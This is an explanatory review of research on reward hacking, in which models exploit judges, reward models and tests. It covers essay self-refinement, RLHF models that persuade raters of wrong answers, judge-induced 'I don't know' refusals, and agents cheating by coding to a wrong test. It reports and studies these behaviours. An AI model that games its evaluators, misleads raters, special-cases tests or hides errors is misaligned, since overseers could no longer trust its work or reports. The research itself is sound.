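Essays have no answer key, so a model that revises them depends on a judge's opinion. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether that opinion stays accurate as the model keeps revising.

The experiment started with 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. One copy of a model acted as judge and another as author. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, using a rubric that covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. The author then rewrote the essay, and the judge scored the new version. This continued for five rounds. Neither copy was told that the other was a language model.

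The researchers let the author copy and the judge copy each see either one or three previous rounds of the exchange, which gave four settings. They ran all 23 essays in every setting, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4.

They then hired 23 annotators, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities, to score the essays with the same rubric. Three annotators scored each essay. No annotator saw two versions of the same essay from one run, so they couldn't reward a version just because it came later. The researchers also had a fresh copy of the model score each essay without the earlier dialogue.

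With GPT-3.5, the judge in the dialogue and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores stagnated and then fell in the last round. The fresh judge's scores stayed close to the human scores throughout.

The gap between the judge's scores and human scores appeared when the author and judge were given the same number of previous rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they were given different numbers, the gap became statistically insignificant. The effect was smaller with GPT-4. The GPT-4 judge still scored the revised essays higher than people did, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds.

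Grammar and punctuation were the only criteria on which GPT-3.5's judge and the human annotators both gave higher scores as the revisions continued. For depth, details and style, the human scores leveled off after one round or eventually fell. This fits the later finding that self-correction works best on answers that are easy to check, since grammar mistakes are easier to check than a lack of depth.

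The result counts as reward hacking because the judge's scores rose without a matching improvement in the essays. It isn't direct evidence that the model concealed errors, since the annotators rated quality and didn't count errors. Stock phrases, for example, can raise an essay's score from the judge and lower its rating from human readers without hiding any errors.

### Shared misreadings or a prediction of the judge?

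Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge relied on the same shortcuts because they were the same model. If GPT-3.5 tends to treat ornate wording as vivid detail, the author will add ornate wording to improve the essay, and the judge will score the revision higher. This can happen even if the author has no information about the judge.

The experiment favors this explanation over the possibility that the author model learned to predict the judge. The researchers didn't change the model's weights, so it couldn't carry what it learned about the judge from one essay to the next. It could still have learned about the judge within a dialogue, where it saw the judge's scores and comments. But if that had caused the gap, the gap should have persisted when the author saw three rounds and the judge saw one, because the author had more to learn from than it would have had after one round.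 Instead, the gap became insignificant.

A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 did not overrate the essays, which also suggests that the author had not learned what GPT-3.5 generally overrates.

That result also complicates the explanation based on shared shortcuts. The fresh judge was the same model as the author, so having the same weights can't have been enough. Pan and colleagues propose that the shared dialogue leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. As the dialogue grows, the opening instructions that give the copies different roles make up a smaller share of what they read.

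A simpler explanation is that a judge gives a higher score when it sees that the author has followed its advice. This would explain why the fresh judge was less generous, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap depended on whether both copies saw the same amount of history. With only 23 essays per setting, the study could also have missed a real gap where it found no significant one. The evidence favors shared misreadings, but the exact mechanism is uncertain.

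Scores can also rise in revision loops that don't predict how the evaluator will behave. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of computer code closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable ratings, so the software filled in a default rating of 3 out of 5 for everything. These defaults happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system kept the broken instructions.

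In another case, the judge checked whether an agent gave the right reasons for its findings. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that a change to the agent's instructions raised its pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of reported defects that were real didn't change. This is closer to concealment, although that share doesn't measure the defects the agent didn't report. Some information about the judge's preferences did end up in the agent's instructions. But Wahi notes that the process that revises the instructions doesn't need to represent the judge's weakness, because it can be enough to keep whatever scores well.

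### Revisers that learn from the judge's scores

Unlike the author in the essay experiment, a model trained on the judge's scores has its weights updated after each batch of essays, so what the judge scores highly on one essay can affect how the model revises later ones. If the reviser and the judge are different models, they might share fewer misreadings at the start, but training could still teach the reviser what that particular judge scores highly. A fresh copy of the judge would no longer be a safeguard, because it would also score the reviser's learned habits highly, even without any shared dialogue.

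If the critiques and rewrites in Constitutional AI rest on the same misreading of a principle, the model trained on the rewritten replies may learn that misreading and fail to notice the errors it causes.

The essay experiment therefore can't show whether training a reviser would teach it to predict its judge. DeepSeekMath-V2's proof-writing model earned part of its reward for predicting its verifier's score. A reviser without such a reward could still improve its score by learning a fixed habit, such as adding ornate wording to every essay, and never learn which weak passages its judge will accept and which it will criticize.

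## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead evaluators?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They trained models on stand-ins for human approval and then had people judge the answers. The models gave hardly any more correct answers than before, but people accepted more of their wrong ones. Unlike the essay experiment, this one changed the models' weights.

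These models answered questions and wrote programs but didn't critique or revise anything. The study is still relevant to models that do, because their training also rewards an evaluator's approval. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the reading half of the experiment, and the two groups still disagree about what the results show.

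### How the experiment worked

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about texts that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to choose between two answers, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and argue for its choice. Several people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

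Collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues used automatic substitutes:

- One reward model for QuALITY had learned to imitate people's judgments of answers and arguments, which came from an earlier study of AI debate.
- A more general reward model, also for QuALITY, had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
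- On APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

The reward for programs used two simple tests, based on a pilot study in which people checking a program wrote 2.4 simple tests on average. The verdicts from these two tests had a correlation of 0.59 with those of human raters, compared with 0.49 for the full set of tests. The correlation between one rater and another was only slightly higher, at 0.63.

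After training, 35 people with experience in reading and question answering judged the QuALITY answers. They had access to the text and three minutes for each answer. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had 10 minutes for each program and could write and run tests. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and none of them saw the same question twice. Their verdicts were not used in training, so anything the models learned about human raters during training had to come through the substitutes.

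### More approval, but hardly more correct answers

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column shows the false positive rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters judged more than half of these wrong answers to be correct.

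Raters put at least as much effort into evaluating the trained model. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the rise didn't come from a few gullible people. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

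Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the substitute rewards. This suggests that flaws in the substitute rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the larger increase.

### Fewer of the errors that raters look for

The reasons raters gave for their verdicts help explain why they accepted more wrong answers. On QuALITY, the original model often contradicted itself, for example by arguing for one answer and then choosing the other. The trained model argued consistently and quoted evidence that looked relevant, though some of it was invented. Some of its arguments rested on a subtle mistake about cause and effect, much like the "because" in the library summary. The original model's causal mistakes were more obvious, and raters often caught them.

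The programming results are the most relevant to what a model learns about its evaluators. Raters often first looked for code that would break in unusual cases, such as a line that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these errors, but its programs were still wrong.

In one problem, people line up for 25-ruble cinema tickets with bills of 25, 50 or 100 rubles, and the program has to work out whether the clerk can give everyone change. The original model's program read the bills of the previous two people in line without checking that there were two, and raters easily saw that it was wrong. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it made that check and passed all five tests that a rater wrote for it.

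The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, the small named blocks that each do one part of a job. In one pair, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%. The original model's program was laid out clearly enough for raters to see that it left out a condition. They couldn't follow the trained model's program, so they relied on three tests of their own, and it passed all three.

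A model that could predict its raters would probably write programs like these. Wen and colleagues suggest that the models "may learn to predict and hack" the tests that people write, but they didn't measure this, and the reward can produce the same programs without any prediction. A program earned full reward by passing two simple tests, and raters also write simple tests, so a model that had learned only to handle simple inputs would pass both. The reward could also explain the missing edge-case errors, because a program that breaks when only one person is in line may fail a simple test and earn nothing.

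A model trained with weak tests may not learn new ways to go wrong. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on programming problems, rewarding them for passing either about three tests per problem or about a hundred. Many programs passed the smaller sets but failed the larger ones, and in the main experiment nearly half of those programs contained real bugs. The share of programs that passed only the smaller sets was already at its long-run level in the first steps of training and didn't grow over 400 steps. Untrained models wrote the same wrong programs, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded mistakes the models were already making. The experiment had no human raters, and larger models or longer training might give a different result.

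Wen and colleagues also probed the models' internal states to test whether the models could tell that their programs were wrong. The same method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On the model trained for approval, it did little better than chance. Perhaps this model had no information about its mistakes, in which case it couldn't have predicted which of them raters would miss. Alternatively, the probe may have picked up something specific to deliberate flaws, so the result is weak evidence either way.

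### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the study and started by rerunning the QuALITY experiment with the original code and the general reward model. Reward again went up and accuracy went down somewhat. But in each run, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. The model that Wen and colleagues had released from before reinforcement learning already chose B 88.5% of the time.

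Judging from the code, this probably happened because the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it, so its scores contained almost no information about correctness.

The model in training didn't have the full text either, because the code cut its copy to fewer than 500 tokens, less than a tenth of the average text. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions and found that, in 86% to 88% of examples, the shortened one didn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

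This limits how accurate the model can be. If 12% of the shortened stories contain the answer and the model guesses on the rest, it will be right at most 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 56% of the time, unless the wording of the options hints at the answer. The models in the original study started at about 52%, so their lack of improvement on QuALITY was almost inevitable. It is weak evidence of how training on approval affects a model that can find the right answer.

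Wen and colleagues presented their pipeline as an example of "standard, innocuous practices", in contrast to earlier studies with rewards designed to be hacked. Chandna and colleagues say the paper mentions neither the missing story nor the shortened one. That is slightly unfair, since a table in the appendix lists what the reward models received, and the story isn't included. But few readers would have worked out from the table that the reward model couldn't check the answers.

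### What happened with the full story

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, this time giving both the model and the reward model the full story. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 can't take in texts that long. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

Any of these changes could have produced the improvement. To isolate the effect of the story, they kept the new model and prompts but again withheld the story from the reward model and cut the other copy short.

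| Setup | Story | Accuracy after training | Did accuracy fall as reward rose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompts | Missing or cut | About 50% | Yes |
| New model and prompts | Complete | 72% | No |
| New model and prompts | Missing or cut | Little better than chance | No |

The second and third rows differ only in the story, so the story accounts for nearly all the gain in accuracy. This strongly supports the claim that the original setup kept the model from learning the task.

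Chandna and colleagues conclude more than their table supports. They write that the reward hacking was "entirely due to" the missing and shortened stories, but it didn't return when they removed the story again. The newer model or the new prompts must also have made some difference, and they acknowledge that they didn't separate those two changes. A single run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days, and they could do only one run at a time.

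They also count reward hacking only when reward rises and accuracy falls. A broader definition would include any case where a model gains reward without doing the task better. Their note on the plotted results implies that reward rose in the third setup too, while accuracy stayed near chance. That could mean the model's arguments became more persuasive without becoming more accurate, which is roughly the original study's claim.

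Only human raters could settle this, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. They argue that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can mislead people in the same way, so preventing the exploitation should largely prevent the misleading. This is reasonable, but a model can become more accurate and also more convincing when it is wrong.

Nobody knows how often raters would really have accepted wrong answers, but suppose they accepted 47% of them before the new training and 70% after it, as in the original study. Before training, 51% of answers were wrong, so raters would have accepted a wrong answer in 24% of all cases. After training, 28% were wrong, so the figure would have been 20%. Raters would have been misled slightly less often overall, even though the remaining errors would have been much harder to notice.

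The rerun also covers only one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues expect the task-specific reward model to have the same defect, because it wasn't given the story either, but they didn't retrain with that model. They also didn't retrain on APPS, where they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Such a tight limit could favor dense programs with few helper functions, which would explain why raters found the programs hard to read.

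The length limits would not explain why the trained model's wrong programs passed the raters' tests. The control experiment also suggests that they are not the full explanation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing every test, presumably with the same length limits, raters accepted far fewer wrong programs than after training on the two simplest tests. In an earlier version of their critique, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the length limits accounted for most of the effect on programming.

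### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied that flawed supervision was part of the design. They describe the study as a model organism, which in AI research means a system built with a known weakness to study its effects. They point out that they never told the models to deceive anyone, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, using an exploitable reward doesn't make the resulting behavior intentional, since every reward model trained on human preferences has flaws.

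They also defend leaving the story out, arguing that a reward model without it is a fair substitute for a real rater who has too little time to check a long text. Their data lend this some support. Even before training, raters who had the story and three minutes to use it were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, not much better than guessing.

But a rater who occasionally checks the text rejects wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, and a model can learn from that difference over thousands of examples. A reward model that never sees the text provides almost no such difference. In the debate study that the reply cites as a precedent, judges also had some help, such as an opposing argument or a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine.

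The reply is least convincing on the shortened stories. Wen and colleagues say that common training software shortens texts this way, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to accept it. That may be true, but it has nothing to do with human raters, whose lack of time doesn't prevent the model from reading the whole story. The experiment cut the model's copy and so removed the option of earning approval by being right, which most developers would try hard to keep.

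Wen and colleagues still maintain that the deception was unintended, but accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended. For understanding what ordinary training does, the study's setup matters more than this label. The researchers aptly describe the study as a model organism, but in doing so they retreat from the paper's claim to have studied standard practice.

### What remains of the finding

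On QuALITY, the study shows that a model can learn to persuade hurried people of wrong answers when its reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The flaws in training don't change the finding that people accepted more of those wrong answers. The study doesn't show that a model would learn to do this if it could read the text and its evaluator could sometimes check answers against it. The APPS result is closer to ordinary practice, because programmers rely on a few simple tests, but it comes from ten raters and one model, and nobody has repeated it.

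Both groups accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues call this clearly true in theory and say it has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Separately, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and that on the Marketplace benchmark it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague qualifiers and statements that are true but misleading. The two groups disagree about how often and how strongly this happens when developers use a sound setup and train on ratings from paid annotators.

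Neither group measured whether a model could predict what its raters would miss. A model needs some idea of which answers are wrong to make that prediction, and one that answers B to nearly every question after reading a tenth of the story usually has none. It may have learned that confident arguments with plenty of quotations win approval, and it would use them for both right and wrong answers. Raters would then miss more errors, even though the model had no information about which ones they would miss.

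On APPS, it is more plausible that a model predicts its raters' mistakes, because it can inspect the whole program it wrote and, for about two thirds of the problems, the whole description. Wen and colleagues recorded which wrong programs each rater accepted, but they never asked the models to identify those programs in advance, before or after training. Their results therefore can't distinguish a model that predicts its raters from one that has learned to get the easy cases right.

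## What does a model learn about the judge that rewards it?

If a model has learned to predict its judge, it should also predict the judge's verdicts on questions it wasn't trained on. Testing this with human judges would require them to rate thousands of extra answers. The test takes little effort when the judge is a model, because researchers can get its verdict on any answer.

Yue and Vance did this in 814 training runs. The trained models mostly memorized the wrong answers that their judge had rewarded, one question at a time. But when the judge had rejected several right answers of the same kind, the models often gave up on that whole kind of question.

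### Learning when to say "I don't know"

Yue and Vance trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer scored 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 otherwise, while "I don't know" always received 0.5. Answering therefore had the higher expected score only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 training questions and about 750 new ones for testing.

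Some runs graded answers with an answer key, and others used a judge model. The judge estimated the probability that an answer was right, without seeing the correct one, and accepted the answer if that probability was above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a judge with 9 billion parameters accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained with it learned to answer everything. The researchers therefore raised the thresholds. In the strictest setting, each judge accepted only about 35% of the answers, so it also rejected many right ones.

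### Rewarded wrong answers stay with their questions

On training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the model they had rewarded 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, so each model had learned wrong answers that its own judge was especially likely to accept. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. It should have stayed much larger if the models had learned what kind of wrong answer their judge accepts.

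To see what pure memorization looks like, Yue and Vance built a grader with no pattern to learn. It accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by an effectively random formula. Among wrong answers that the untrained Qwen model had given in 2 to 7 of 32 attempts, 26% of those the grader accepted became the model's final answer, compared with 0.5% of those it rejected. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the models' wrong answers to training questions but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance. Results with real judges were similar.

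Comparing judges only with each other leaves out any mistake they all make. When Yue and Vance compared the judges with graders that made random errors, about a quarter of the effect carried over to new questions. The form of the answer and the kind of question explained most of this. In another test, a grader accepted most wrong answers that were at least five words long, and about two thirds of that effect carried over. The models had learned something about what judges in general accept, but very little about how their own judge differed from others.

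A model is much more likely to repeat an error in other texts if the rater misses it regularly than if the rater misses it once by chance. When a rater regularly accepts unsupported explanations, the model is rewarded for a pattern it can recognize elsewhere, whereas a single overlooked false date teaches it little beyond that date.

### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

Before training, Llama could name 187 of 270 capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. After training with the 9-billion-parameter judge at its strictest threshold, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187, although none of the questions had appeared in training. It still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries.

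The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the right answer for the Roman Republic but rejected it because its threshold for accepting an answer was about 98%. The training set contained 17 questions about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

To test whether so few verdicts could cause the refusals, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts on the training questions. The list copied the judge's rejections at a more lenient threshold, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They then changed only the verdicts on the 12 former-state answers:

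- When the list accepted all 12, Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals it had known.
- When the list rejected all 12, Llama refused 90%.

Each figure is the average of three runs. The refusal rate was at most 13% in every run where the 12 were accepted and at least 79% in every run where they were rejected. Llama refused no more than 2% of questions about present-day capitals in either case, so the verdicts affected one category but not the closely related one.

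The researchers also varied the number of rejected answers, this time copying a different judge at its strictest threshold:

| Former-state answers rejected, of 12 | Unseen former-state capitals refused: Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The refusals in the top row come from the list's general strictness, since it still rejected many other right answers. Four more rejections among 750 questions were enough to make Llama refuse most of the category.

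When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama models trained with the strict judge correctly named 94% of the capitals they had previously declined to name. Training had changed whether the models answered but left nearly all of their knowledge of the capitals intact.

Using more judges didn't prevent the loss. With a majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, Llama refused 95% of the questions about former-state capitals and Qwen refused 85%, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers.

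### Why this is an inherited blind spot

The experiment with the fixed list is the best evidence that the models had not learned to predict a judge. The list contained verdicts only on the training questions, so it had no verdict on the capital of Yugoslavia for a model to predict. Llama still refused to name capitals that weren't in the training questions, because it had generalized from its own rejected answers.

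With a real judge, we can compare the model's refusals with what the judge would have decided. At the strictest threshold, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted, depending on the judge. It also answered most of the present-day capitals that its judge would have rejected. One judge would have rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right and 46% of the present-day ones. After training with that judge, Llama refused 89% of the former-state capitals but only 5% of the present-day ones.

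The model could still be predicting the judge, but only by category. If a judge rejects 84% of answers about former states, answering earns 0.16 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0.5, so a model that can't tell which of those answers the judge will accept scores best by saying "I don't know" to every question about former states.

The results at the lenient threshold count against this reply. There, the 9-billion-parameter judge would have rejected only 30% of Llama's right answers about unseen former states, so answering would have earned 0.7 points on average. Llama still declined to give 42% of these answers, although the rate varied between 10% and 68% across five runs. In training, the judge had by chance rejected a high share of the answers, 6 of 12. Llama had learned from those 12 verdicts and was wrong about its judge even for the category as a whole.

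Yue and Vance never asked the models to predict a verdict, so the models may have contained information about their judges that their answers did not show. Some indirect evidence suggests that the models' refusals required little such information. A probe of the untrained model's internal states, fitted to the judge's verdicts on the training questions, predicted the trained model's refusals with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. A probe with no access to the verdicts scored 0.90.

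The study covers short answers from fairly small models, and its training method kept the models close to their original behavior. Yue and Vance also tried to set up a similar test with open-ended requests, but they could not find out whether a blind spot would spread in the same way because the judges' rejections there did not cluster by category.

### More approval without more correct answers

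The former-state capitals were right answers that a judge rejected. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) studied the opposite mistake, wrong answers that a judge accepts. Wang trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The reward was the score given by a judge model with fixed weights. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer.

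There were 12 combinations of model and judge. The judge's acceptance of answers to 200 held-out problems rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. Accuracy on the same problems did not detectably improve in any of the 12. (With two to four runs per combination, small gains could have gone unnoticed.)

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for instance, went from accepting 57% of the smaller model's answers to accepting 91%, while the accuracy of those answers fell from 33% to 25%. So at least 66 of every 91 answers the judge accepted after training were wrong.

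Wang also trained both models with a reward for correct answers, to check whether they could have improved. The larger model gained 5.4 percentage points, so its lack of progress under the judges was due to the judges' reward. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero, so it might not have improved in such a short training run under any reward. But its accuracy stayed close to where it started, at 32%, so the judges' reward seems responsible for the much lower accuracy it reached with some judges.

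The next table shows the smaller model's results with each of seven judges. Wang set each threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. The false positive rates come from answers to training problems, and accuracy comes from the held-out problems, where it started at 33%.

| Judge | False positive rate before training | Late in training | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
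| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Across all 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start also tended to accept fewer wrong answers by the end (a correlation of −0.69). Size alone is a poor guide across families, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did no better than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

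The accepted wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model works out each number correctly but adds them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest Qwen judge accepts the answer. Among 220 accepted answers that Wang examined with the help of an AI model, the most common fault was a wrong solution plan (127 answers), followed by arithmetic slips (54). These slips were no more common under weaker judges, although one might expect them to be if the models had learned that weaker judges are bad at arithmetic.

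### How selection alone favors missed errors

A model can start producing more of the errors its judge misses without having any representation of the judge. The judge accepts some outputs, and training makes similar ones more frequent, including those with errors the judge didn't catch.

Suppose that 40% of a model's business reports are sound, 30% contain an arithmetic slip and 30% contain a false citation. The rater approves every sound report but misses 10% of the slips and 80% of the false citations. After each round, the model learns to write the three kinds of report in the proportions found among the approved reports.

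| | Sound | Slip | False citation | Approved by rater | Faulty reports approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 30% | 67% | 45% |
| After one round | 60% | 4% | 36% | 89% | 72% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 1% | 32% | 93% | 79% |

The slips almost disappear. False citations become more common at first because they take up part of the share that the slips lose, and after two rounds they are still slightly more common than at the start. The rater now approves 79% of the faulty reports, up from 45%. The model has only produced more of whatever the rater approved, although these figures alone might suggest that it had learned about the rater.

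Selection can widen the gap between a judge's approval and correctness even when the model learns nothing. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model wrote 16 programs for each coding problem, and a judge picked the one it scored highest. With a single program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the rate at which programs passed their tests. With the highest-scoring of the 16 programs, the gap grew to 59 points, while the pass rate hardly changed (27% and 29%). The model's weights stayed the same and it received no information about the judge's scores, so the larger gap can't have come from anything it learned about the judge.

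Zhou also trained models on their own verdicts, so the same model was both author and judge, as in the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues. On grade-school mathematics, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was this low because Zhou's answer format suppressed the model's reasoning. When the model could reason first, it was right much more often, and the gap between approval and accuracy was far smaller.

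After this training, the model's wrong answers also fooled judges that weren't used in it. A larger Qwen judge accepted 57% of the model's wrong answers before the training and 77% after it, and a judge from Google's Gemma family went from 76% to 92%. Much of what the model learned was therefore how to write wrong answers that judges in general find plausible. Wang found less transfer. Wrong answers that had passed the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while those that had passed the stronger Qwen judges fooled it to some extent. Selection can explain both results, because it favors any error that gets past the judge, whether or not other judges would miss it too.

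In one of Wang's examples, this process could build on a wrong answer that the judge already accepted before training. The smaller model had given two wrong answers to a problem about city populations, and the 3-billion-parameter judge rejected one and accepted the other with a score of 0.32. At step 22 of training, the model gave a new wrong answer to the same problem, and the judge scored it 0.68.

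If selection is the main mechanism, the effect of a judge's mistake should depend on how often the model makes the corresponding error before training and how much reward that error earns compared with the alternatives. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested deliberately faulty checkers and reports a similar pattern. The harm depended mainly on how often the wrongly rewarded behavior appeared at the start and how closely it coincided with correct answers.

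*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an extreme case from those experiments. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The model did not exploit a similar trigger that worked only half the time. A model that is usually right gets more reward by answering properly than by using a trick that fails half the time, and it needs no idea of what a checker is to learn either behavior.

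Selection doesn't always make missed errors more common. In Zhang's experiment, the wrong programs that passed the weak tests didn't spread, probably because correct programs received just as much reward.

The online essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues more generally that a system can behave so as to get reward without explicitly representing reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that many motivations could lead to behavior that scores well in training, so training could produce any of them. According to a follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, motivations that produce identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes once the model is in use.

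A judge may accept more of a model's errors because the model predicts what the judge will miss, or only because the model has kept what passed. The second explanation, selection, needs fewer assumptions, and Zhou's experiment shows that selection can produce a large effect without training. But selection would also favor a model that did predict its judge, so these results don't rule out prediction.

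### Copying a cheat after its rejection

A model can also learn about an evaluator from what it reads during a task, without any change to its weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code tailored to the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent could submit correct code that failed, report the problem, or cheat by making its code return the wrong answer that the test expected. In many experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

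When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Many agents still cheated after seeing in the record that the cheat had been rejected. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, the share who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", 59 still cheated.

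Some of the results suggest that agents use information about their evaluator. They copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted. A single sentence about the grader also increased cheating among agents that had seen no cheat to copy. After reading that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents with an empty record and no such sentence.

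The agents' response to rejection doesn't fit the idea that they were closely tracking the evaluator. An agent trying to submit whatever the reviewer would accept should have dropped a method the reviewer had just rejected. However, the agents could run the visible tests and see that the cheat passed. Some may have given the test result more weight than the label, which would be a poor way to predict the reviewer but a reasonable way to predict an automatic grader. Vaid did not ask the agents what verdict they expected, so the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

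Vaid offers two explanations for why cheats spread. The label "accepted" may act as permission, and the record may also show agents code that works. The second explains why even rejected cheats spread, since agents can copy the code just as easily whatever its label. Neither explanation requires an agent to predict which errors the evaluator will miss.

When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. It had the same evidence as the other models that cheating would pass, but responded to it differently.

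### From answers to critiques

None of these experiments involved training a critic. Yue and Vance and Wang trained models to answer questions, and Vaid's agents, whose weights were fixed, wrote code. Applying the results to critique-and-revise training therefore requires some guesswork.

The experiment on capitals suggests one way a critic could develop a blind spot. Suppose a critic objects to unsupported causal claims in a dozen summaries, and the rater, who hasn't compared the summaries with their sources, marks the objections as wrong. The critic might then stop raising such objections even though it can still detect the problem, just as Llama could still name the capital of Yugoslavia. To a reader, the critic would seem to be deliberately leaving out errors that the rater tends to miss.

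Training would also select for the critiques that raters reward. If raters give full marks to critiques that point out only a wrong date, the model will write more critiques like that.

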